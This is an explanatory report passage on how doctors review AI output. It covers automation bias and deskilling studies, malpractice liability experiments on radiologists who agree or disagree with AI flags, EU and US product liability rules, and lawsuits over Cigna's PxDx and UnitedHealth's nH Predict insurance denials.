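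The study was observational and compared two periods, so it does not prove that AI erodes skill, though news reports often treat it as proof. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways, and the endoscopists may have been busier or more tired in the later months. Without similar centres that never adopted AI, the study cannot separate the software's effect from other changes over time. It also cannot distinguish lost skill from a change of habit, such as waiting for a marker that would not appear.

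Endoscopists at the centres were also still using the AI for other patients, so the study does not show whether detection would recover once they stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested this at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

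| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after using it than before. This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced group, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and some of the inexperienced group may have improved just through practice. Both studies could be right if regular use makes endoscopists less watchful and the effect fades after they stop. Hospitals that never switch the software off would then not see the recovery.

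### From the laboratory to the clinic

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in practice. The advice was wrong in 30% of the main set in Dratsch's experiment, 47% of the Nottingham set and half the cases in the flawed ChatGPT group. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts the prevalence of disease in North American breast screening at about 0.4%. At that rate, software that missed one cancer in ten would miss a cancer in one of every 2,500 mammograms.

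Such rare errors may be harder to notice. Wolfe notes that people searching images miss their target more often as it becomes rarer. A radiologist who has watched the software correctly clear thousands of women also has much more reason to trust it than Dratsch's readers had after ten correct suggestions. For both reasons, the experiments may understate the problem. A test set full of cancers can also change how readily radiologists call an image suspicious, which *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* examines.

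Readers in an experiment may take less care because their mistakes harm no real patients. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by comparing their participants with the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients, and found no discernible difference in accuracy. Participants in other experiments may have been less careful than usual, or more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

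Readers in these experiments faced no risk of being sued, and none of the experiments simulated a lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit might make a doctor search harder, or follow a doubtful AI flag to avoid a record of having dismissed it.

Software can do more good than harm even if its errors have a large effect on readers in the laboratory. Among 10,000 women with 40 cancers, software that misses one in ten would miss four. At the Nottingham rates, readers would find 2.8 of those four unaided and 1.6 with the software, a loss of about 1.3 cancers. The software would offset this loss if it raised readers' detection rate for the other 36 by about four percentage points. If it missed 12 of the 40, it would need to raise the rate for the remaining 28 by about 14 points.

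Evidence from routine work is scarcer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists using software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their disagreement with the software fell sharply at first and then levelled off, which could mean that they had learned when to trust it or had stopped questioning it. They accepted negative results more readily than positive ones. This is reasonable if negative results are more often right, but it creates the most opportunity for errors of omission. Follow-up scans were more likely to support radiologists when they had diagnosed a clot that the software had not found than when they had rejected a positive result. They may therefore have been too quick to dismiss some correct flags, although doctors order follow-up scans for only some patients, and clots can change before then.

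### Why over-reliance and under-reliance need different remedies

Readers who rely too much on the software need to form an independent view, for example by having enough time to read the image before the advice appears. Readers who rely too little may already have a sound independent view, but need to know how accurate the software is on similar patients. Readers who count the same evidence twice need to know what information the software used.

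Measures that reduce over-reliance on AI can worsen under-reliance, and the reverse is also true. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may help readers like those in Nottingham who missed unflagged cancers, but it would give the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment another reason to discount advice that they already undervalued. Requiring doctors to explain in writing why they overruled the software might stop some careless rejections of correct output, but it would also make agreeing the quicker choice when the software is wrong.

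It is similarly uncertain whether making doctors answer for their decisions helps. Dratsch told the RSNA, a professional society for radiologists, that ensuring users feel accountable can help reduce automation bias, but the mammogram experiment did not test this. Accountable doctors have a reason to care about the answer, but when they disagree with the software, they still need a way to judge which of them is more likely to be right.

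A hospital could use the comparison of overrule rates described in the first section to tell which fault its own readers have. Readers who overrule 30% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones are probably missing errors because they trust the software too much. Readers who overrule 90% of wrong outputs and 25% of right ones catch most errors but also reject many correct outputs. If the software is right 95% of the time and overruling a wrong output always produces the right answer, the first group would end up with the wrong answer in about 4.5% of cases and the second in about 24%.

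## Malpractice law and the missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues used an invented case to test how jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI. In the case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with what looks like a stroke. The drug t-PA can dissolve a clot blocking an artery in the brain, but it can also make bleeding in the brain much worse, so the patient has a CT scan first. AI software flags a bleed, the radiologist sees none, and a doctor gives the patient t-PA. The bleed worsens, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage and sues the radiologist.

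### Right or wrong, agree or disagree

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how American malpractice law would treat doctors who follow or reject AI advice. They considered eight scenarios, which differed in whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was right and whether the doctor followed it. According to Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care and the patient was injured, whatever the AI advised. The same approach gives four combinations for a scan on which the software flags a bleed.

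| The AI's flag | The radiologist | What happens to the patient | Claim against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | Doctors withhold t-PA and treat the bleed | None over the reading |
| Right | Disagrees | t-PA worsens the bleed | Strong, if a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed |
| Wrong | Agrees | Doctors withhold t-PA and the clot does more damage | Possible, but hard to prove |
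| Wrong | Disagrees | Doctors give t-PA in time | None over the reading |

Two of the four can lead to a claim, but the risks are unequal. A patient who went without t-PA must usually prove that the drug would more likely than not have prevented the damage. In the main American trial, published in 1995, t-PA raised the share of patients who recovered with little or no disability by only about 11 to 13 percentage points. Many such claims therefore fail, except in states that compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. After a missed bleed, it is usually easier to prove that the misreading caused the injury.

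The software can also miss a bleed. If the radiologist finds it anyway, nobody is harmed. If both miss it, the radiologist can't simply blame the software, because they were still required to read the scan.

Missing a bleed is not negligent in itself, but this is hard to explain to a jury. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that jurors who can see an abnormality once someone points it out are reluctant to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. The radiologist can normally answer that nobody had pointed it out at the time, but not if the record shows that an AI flagged it.

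### How custom could change from discouraging AI to requiring it

American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what others in their specialty ordinarily do. While few radiologists use AI, a radiologist can ignore it without departing from custom, but can't rely on it to justify a departure from normal practice and still be following custom. Price and colleagues therefore thought that the legally safest use of AI was "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". Using AI only for confirmation wastes much of its value, because software can improve a doctor's decision only when its output differs from the doctor's own judgment.

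If most radiologists start to rely on AI, custom will favour it. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected this to happen in stages, with doctors able to cite AI advice as a defence well before courts penalised them for rejecting it. FDA clearance and professional guidelines could speed up the change. A rule that protects doctors who follow a respectable minority of their profession would slow it down. The Bolam test gives similar protection in English law, where a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. The test still applies to AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

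Courts can also require more than customary practice. In 1974 the Washington Supreme Court found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, even though their profession did not routinely test people that young. A court might similarly find a doctor negligent for not using inexpensive software that catches deadly bleeds. In focus groups, 18 American and European surgeons generally did not regard AI as part of the standard of care, but many expected it to become so, according to Medical Economics (2025).

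If the new custom among careful radiologists is to respond to a flag by reopening the scan and examining the marked area, the law would require a real check. If the custom is just to accept the flag, the law would protect radiologists who do the same. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that doctors could face pressure to defer to AI against their own judgment.

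### Jurors who already give AI weight

Ordinary people may accept doctors' use of AI before it becomes customary. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who chose a chemotherapy dose after receiving AI advice. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

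| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

The ratings depended on the AI's advice as well as on custom. In 2020, participants rated a dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it, whether or not it was the standard dose, but only 0.68 points higher if it was standard. By 2023 these effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. Participants may have become less impressed by AI, but the two surveys also used different recruitment panels. The German doctors were more lenient overall, and they too rated a nonstandard dose much higher when the AI had recommended it.

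### What jurors made of the missed bleed

Bernstein and colleagues tested the brain-bleed case in a study in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In a second case, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The study had 1,334 participants, in groups of 652 and 682, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five conditions:

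- The case did not mention AI.
- The AI also missed the abnormality.
- The AI found the abnormality.
- The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often the AI is wrong.
- The AI found it, and participants learned how often the AI is wrong.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports how often participants sided with a patient whose radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% did when no AI was used, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleed, which is good evidence that a correct flag hurts the radiologist's defence. When the AI had missed the bleed too, half sided with the patient. This is only weak evidence that a shared mistake helps the defence, because with only about 130 people in each group, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance.

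Telling participants about the AI's error rate made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third after participants learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it clears that contain a bleed. Bernstein suggested that people often assume AI gets everything right, and said that learning its error rates also made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

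For a flagged scan, the relevant figure is the share of flags that are wrong. In an invented example, software detects 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of healthy scans. If 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, the software raises 90 correct flags and 45 false ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 show a bleed, about 73% are wrong. A jury that hears only that the software is "90% accurate at finding bleeds" could badly misjudge a radiologist who dismissed a flag.

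### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of work matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that 282 participants judged the same missed bleed in two scenarios. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI, then again after seeing the flag. In both, the radiologist reported no bleed and the patient suffered the same injury.

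The patient won the support of 106 of the 142 participants (74.7%) who judged the single reading and 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who judged the double reading. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The double-reading result is also close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment's case without AI, although the two experiments had different participants.

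The radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, although Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, describes the jurors as penalising doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp an AI finding. Jurors may have regarded the earlier reading as a sign of care, or as an independent opinion that happened to be wrong. The researchers did not study the jurors' reasons.

This gives radiologists a legal reason to read the scan before looking at the AI's answer, as the FDA required for CAD in mammography. But the advantage comes from being able to show that the first reading took place, and a hurried reading could leave the same record as a careful one. The record could also count against a radiologist who found the bleed unaided and dropped it because the AI did not flag it. That risk is useful because it gives the radiologist a reason to stand by a correct finding. According to AJMC's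 *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), it is not known whether reading twice also reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

### What the experiments leave out

Participants in the 2026 study read a short case online and answered alone. They received a short explanation of the duty of care, but they did not have to decide whether the mistake caused the injury or how much money to award. Real jurors hear lawyers for both sides and expert witnesses who disagree about what a careful radiologist would have seen. An expert could tell them how often the software is wrong, or show them how obvious the bleed was. Jurors may also look at the scan themselves before deliberating together.

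Deliberation could widen or narrow a difference seen in individual votes. In California, nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case. If jurors voted as the participants did and never changed their minds, nine or more would side with the patient on about 64% of juries for the single reading and about 11% for the double reading. A few persuasive jurors or a good expert could greatly change either figure.

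The overall level of blame is also doubtful. Doctors win most American malpractice trials that reach a verdict, but more than half the participants sided with the patient even when the case did not mention AI. The differences between versions of the case are therefore more informative than the percentages. Most claims never reach a jury, as Tobia and colleagues point out, but lawyers negotiate settlements based partly on what they think a jury would do.

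### Does liability encourage review or agreement?

A radiologist who disagrees with a flag can look again, ask a colleague, or accept the flag to be safe. Suppose that after a second look the radiologist still thinks the flag is probably wrong. Considering only the risk of lawsuits, accepting it is safer if

(chance of a bleed) × (radiologist's cost of missing a bleed) > (chance of no bleed) × (radiologist's cost of a false alarm)

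Suppose a missed bleed costs the radiologist 20 times as much as a false alarm, because it is easier to prove in court. The radiologist does better by accepting the flag whenever the chance of a bleed exceeds about 5%. If a missed bleed does the patient only five times as much harm as going without t-PA, accepting the flag is better for the patient only above about 17%. Between 5% and 17%, fear of a lawsuit gives the radiologist a reason to accept the flag even though overruling it would be better for the patient. These numbers are invented, but any similar imbalance in legal risk would have this effect.

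Radiologists have less legal incentive than they should to search for a bleed when the software finds nothing. A radiologist who misses the same bleed as the software can still lose a malpractice suit, but does not have to explain why they dismissed a flag. One of the researchers told Radiology Business, in *Medical malpractice and AI*, that several biases give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI.

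Research on defensive medicine, care given mainly to avoid lawsuits, also suggests that liability is a crude way to improve review. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue, and found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) studied three states that had made it much harder to sue emergency doctors, and found no fall in the use of CT or MRI scans. The threat of lawsuits seems to add care of little value in some settings and to change little in others. Neither study measured how carefully doctors read scans. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, classifies the idea that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

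Liability may work better on an organisation that sees many claims. Virtual Radiologic, or vRad, an American company that reads scans remotely, used malpractice cases to identify the five conditions that are most costly to miss, including brain bleeds. Carey reports that vRad runs AI only after a radiologist has signed the report, to avoid influencing the first reading. If the AI and the report disagree, a second radiologist examines the case and may send it back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. A disagreement therefore requires a person to look at the image again, and the first radiologist cannot adopt the AI's answer before signing. For a stroke patient, though, a correction after signing may come too late to stop the t-PA.

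### Few claims, and insurance for most of them

Most negligent injuries never lead to a claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed more than 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 and found that only eight of 280 patients injured by negligence had filed one. After adjusting for how they sampled the records, the researchers estimated the rate at about 1.5%. The figure is old but close to the 1% that the first section assumed for missed findings.

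vRad's chief medical officer, Ben Strong, estimates that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 scans, or about one every seven years. Diagnostic error is involved in 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. The average payment in radiology cases was $344,197 from 2010 to 2025. In a large 2011 study by Jena, Seabury and colleagues, about 22% of claims across all specialties led to a payment.

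Together these figures imply an average malpractice payment of about 76 cents per scan. Even if more careful reading eliminated every claim, the average saving would pay for only about 14 seconds of extra reading per scan, at the $3.26 a minute that the radiologist in the first section's example earns. This calculation omits legal costs, and the risk is much higher for scans of possible strokes than for routine ones.

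Insurance weakens the incentive further. American malpractice insurers set premiums mainly by specialty and location, and many give little weight to a doctor's own record. A careless radiologist may therefore pay almost the same as a careful one, and an employer often pays the premium for both. Doctors still face some personal consequences, because a payment on their behalf is recorded in a national database that hospitals check before giving a doctor a post. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which fear of lawsuits was the third most common source of stress, affecting more than 52% of them. Their fear may exceed the financial risk, but it doesn't help them identify which scans need another look.

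### Court cases and exclusions up to late 2026

Courts have given little guidance so far. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found 51 American cases about physical injuries involving software, but few concerned modern AI. In September 2026 Tacconelli and colleagues noted that there was still a lack of real negligence cases on medical AI. The same month NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service, said case law had not yet clarified the standard of care for doctors using AI.

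Regulators have begun receiving complaints about doctors' use of AI. Britain's General Medical Council received eight about individual doctors in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning. It closed six of the eight from 2025 without an investigation.

The lack of judgments does not mean the risk is negligible, because lawsuits over new technology take time. According to Berlin's figures for the Chicago area, the first lawsuit came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. The FDA cleared the first AI triage software for brain bleeds in 2018. Some AI claims may also have ended in confidential settlements.

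Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI, though mainly for policies other than malpractice. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and some professional errors. A doctor's malpractice cover is normally separate from these policies. In 2019, Price and colleagues advised doctors to ask their insurers how they cover AI.

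An exclusion in malpractice policies would greatly increase the reviewer's personal stake, tenfold in the first section's example. But few radiologists would risk several hundred thousand dollars to use software, so they would more likely stop using it. In England, NHS Resolution covers negligence claims over care that involves AI, even if staff used a tool their hospital had not approved.

### When an American patient can sue the maker

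In the brain-bleed case, the patient has little reason to sue the software company, because the software was right. If the software and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the patient could claim that the company developed or tested the software negligently. The patient could also claim strict product liability, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. The defect might be in the design, in the particular copy of the product, or in the instructions and warnings. For example, the company might have failed to warn that the software works poorly on images from certain scanners.

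American courts have been reluctant to apply strict liability to medical software. Many have treated it as a service or as an aid to a doctor who makes the final decision. A missed bleed doesn't prove a defect either, because software that finds 95% of bleeds will miss one in 20 even when it works as advertised. The software's maker can also argue that the radiologist, who had to read the scan anyway, was the cause of the harm. The radiologist's sign-off therefore helps protect the maker, whether or not the radiologist really checked the software's output.

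Federal law protects some device makers from state-law claims, depending on how the FDA reviewed the product. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the strictest kind of review, generally blocks state-law claims that a device is unsafe or ineffective. In 1996 it had allowed such claims against a device that the FDA cleared because it was substantially equivalent to an older one. Most medical AI, including triage software for brain bleeds, has reached the market through this kind of clearance, so its makers usually lack the protection. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the protection covers new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices, such as the first autonomous eye-screening system.

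### What changes in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue software companies. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products. The new rules make several changes that matter for AI:

- Software counts as a product, including AI that a hospital uses through the cloud. Free, open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.
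- A maker can be liable for a defect that appears after sale, for example through an update, if it still controls the software.
- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or its link to the injury once the patient shows that it is likely. The maker can then try to disprove it.
- Patients have up to 25 years to bring a claim, instead of ten, if the injury was slow to appear.

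The patient still has to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, so one missed bleed is not enough proof. But the directive weakens the defence that the radiologist should have caught the error. If a defect and a doctor's mistake both caused the injury, the maker remains liable to the patient for the full amount. The maker may then try to recover a share from the doctor or hospital under national law.

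National negligence law, not the directive, still governs cases where a doctor wrongly rejects a correct flag. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Who should pay for a missed bleed?

Britain is outside the new directive. In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of wrongdoing, argued that British law does not clearly treat AI as a product and so leaves doctors and the NHS "unfairly exposed", according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. The society also warned that doctors could become a "liability sink" for AI mistakes, Patient Safety Learning reports. It has an interest in reducing claims against its members, but its concern is reasonable. As with eye screening, the maker can correct the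 software's faults, while even an attentive radiologist will miss some of its errors.

Figures on claims and insurance suggest that individual radiologists have little financial motive to check AI output, and moving most of the cost of errors to the manufacturer would leave their conscience, reputation and licence at risk as before. The usual objection, that radiologists who no longer pay for errors have less reason to look for them, has some force, especially where a doctor can easily see the software's mistake. But if companies could rely on doctors to pay, they might take less care to warn them about the software's weaknesses. European radiologists are divided on who should be liable. In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's errors, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

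Hospitals may be better placed to pay than radiologists or AI companies. They choose the software, decide how many scans each radiologist reads and can require radiologists to read a scan before seeing the AI's answer. American hospitals are already liable for the negligence of doctors they employ, though often not for that of independent contractors. NHS hospitals in England owe patients a duty that they cannot pass on to a supplier, including when they use AI, according to the law firm Clyde & Co. NHS Resolution expects far more claims against NHS bodies than against AI companies.

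A hospital that paid for every missed bleed would have a reason to compare its software's results with later scans and to hire enough radiologists to check them. It would also see enough cases to learn from, unlike a radiologist who faces one claim in seven years. However, it might choose the cheaper option of ordering radiologists to accept every flag. This would reduce the missed bleeds for which patients sue, but more stroke patients would go without t-PA and would have little chance of proving in court that it would have helped them.

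## Insurance denials signed by doctors in bulk

American health insurers generally pay only for medically necessary care, which roughly means care that accepted medical standards support for the patient's condition. An insurer may decide this before treatment (called prior authorisation), during treatment, or after the doctor has sent the bill. It starts from a written coverage policy that lists the conditions for which it will pay for a test or treatment. Traditionally, a nurse compares the claim with the policy and passes doubtful cases to a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims.

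Insurers can usually approve a claim without a doctor, but many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In California, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny a request as medically unnecessary. These rules are meant to prevent unfair denials, since a refusal overrides the doctor who treated the patient. But the reviewer usually works for the company that wants to control costs. A medical director who overrules a denial commits the insurer, or the employer whose plan it runs, to paying the claim, whereas a radiologist who overrules software uses only a few minutes of an employer's time.

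### Cigna's PxDx system

In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna handled some of these denials. Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It works on bills for care that patients have already received:

1. The patient's doctor sends a bill with one code for the test and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for that test.
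3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, who can sign the denial.

According to internal documents the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Each month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

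One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain. The test found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though van Terheyden would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

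The software probably matched the codes correctly. But a diagnosis code can leave out the reason a doctor ordered a test, so a denial can be wrong even when the software applies the list perfectly. A medical director who checks only the codes will repeat the error. Automation bias explains little of this, because a director who never opens the patient's record has no independent judgment to be biased by the software's output.

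### What an average of 1.2 seconds means

The average doesn't show how long a doctor looked at any one claim. If a doctor selects 50 claims, spends a minute on the batch and signs off on them all with one click, the average is 1.2 seconds, whether the doctor glanced at every line or read one claim for 50 seconds and ignored the rest. The former doctor's description implies only 0.2 seconds a claim, so some batches probably took longer or contained fewer claims.

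The average still lets us estimate how much review was possible. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took Cigna's doctors about 100 hours in total. If reading a patient's file takes two minutes, they could have read about 3,000 files in that time, or 1% of the cases.

The scorecards support a similar conclusion without relying on the 1.2-second figure. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Over 40 eight-hour days, that is less than ten seconds per claim, even if the director did nothing else.

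### Cigna's reply

In a press release, Cigna (2023) complained of "media misrepresentations" and said the process speeds up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On a web page about PxDx, Cigna says the system covers about 50 tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. If the other 6% correspond to the 300,000 denials, PxDx checked about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million without delay. Cigna also points out that no patient is refused care, because the treatment has already happened. The doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied test.

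Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. Cigna is right that matching codes against a list requires no machine learning, but the procedure is still an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Whether PxDx uses machine learning matters little for the quality of review, because a doctor can sign a list of denials without reading it either way.

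In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their cases, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". That is more than clicking, but it does not include the patient's medical record, which held the evidence for van Terheyden's test.

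### Why signing in bulk made small claims worth denying

Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial individually can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to find it cheaper to pay many small claims. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after estimating in 2014 that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing those claims individually, at an assumed $300 each, would have cost $5.3 million, more than twice the saving.

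A rule that made doctors read every file would therefore probably lead insurers to pay many small claims rather than hire more doctors to deny them. Patients like van Terheyden would benefit, but insurers would also pay for more useless tests, and premiums would have to cover the cost. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, defended it by arguing that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care.

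Cigna says the savings go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. The claim about savings is plausible for employers that pay their workers' claims themselves and hire Cigna to administer the plan, though an administrator that keeps costs down can win more clients. Where Cigna is the insurer, lower claims also help its own finances. A monthly count of cases can encourage medical directors to work fast even if nobody receives a bonus for denying claims.

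### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Most had health plans governed by ERISA, the federal law on employer-provided benefits. Under ERISA, a patient who wins usually recovers the unpaid benefit but not compensation for worse health, so the threat of a lawsuit over a $350 test gives an insurer little reason to be careful. The plaintiffs therefore also challenged Cigna's review process, arguing that Cigna had breached its duty to them because their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. They also argued that Cigna had broken California's law on who may deny care.

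*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let both arguments proceed. Cigna had argued that its doctors did make the decisions, since they used the software. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that conflicts with the plans' plain language. He also reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm.

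At this stage the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' account was true, so the ruling means that approving denials this way would be unlawful if it happened as they allege. The judge did not decide whether Cigna did it. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

The ruling also shows how hard it is for patients to learn how an insurer decided their claims. Cigna's medical officer stated that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, had never had a claim denied through PxDx. If they had, he said, Cigna would have sent them a particular letter. The plaintiffs had no evidence against this, so those three could not challenge the system. A fourth, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but said he didn't learn what it meant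 until he read the 2023 article. The judge ruled that Rentsch was too late to sue under California law, but let his claim for breach of duty proceed. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers in other cases have also denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims.

By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides asked the court to set October 29 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the trial was due to begin in November 2027. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

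### The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A wrong decision can do more harm when the patient still needs the care. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, sells private Medicare Advantage plans. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, for example in a nursing home. naviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. If the insurer stops paying, the patient must leave, pay privately or appeal.

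In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors, made staff follow its estimates under threat of dismissal, and knew that patients won over 90% of their appeals. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says instead that nH Predict only helps with planning. According to the memorandum, naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care, but only its approximately 122 medical directors can deny it, after reviewing the patient's clinical information individually.

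In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two rest on UnitedHealth's contract with its members, which says its clinical staff and physicians make the coverage decisions. Patients must normally finish Medicare's four-level appeals process before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. The judge excused them because, on their account, UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won and paid the few claims that neared the final level, so that no case could finish the process. UnitedHealth has not yet had to answer these allegations at trial.

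The most informative ruling on human review is the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026). It requires UnitedHealth to disclose documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how much the company expected to save, and how it paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool, but can withhold the source code. These records could show how often medical directors approved longer stays than nH Predict had estimated, which would be much better evidence of their independence than their signatures are.

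The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account but does not prove it, because naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the software.

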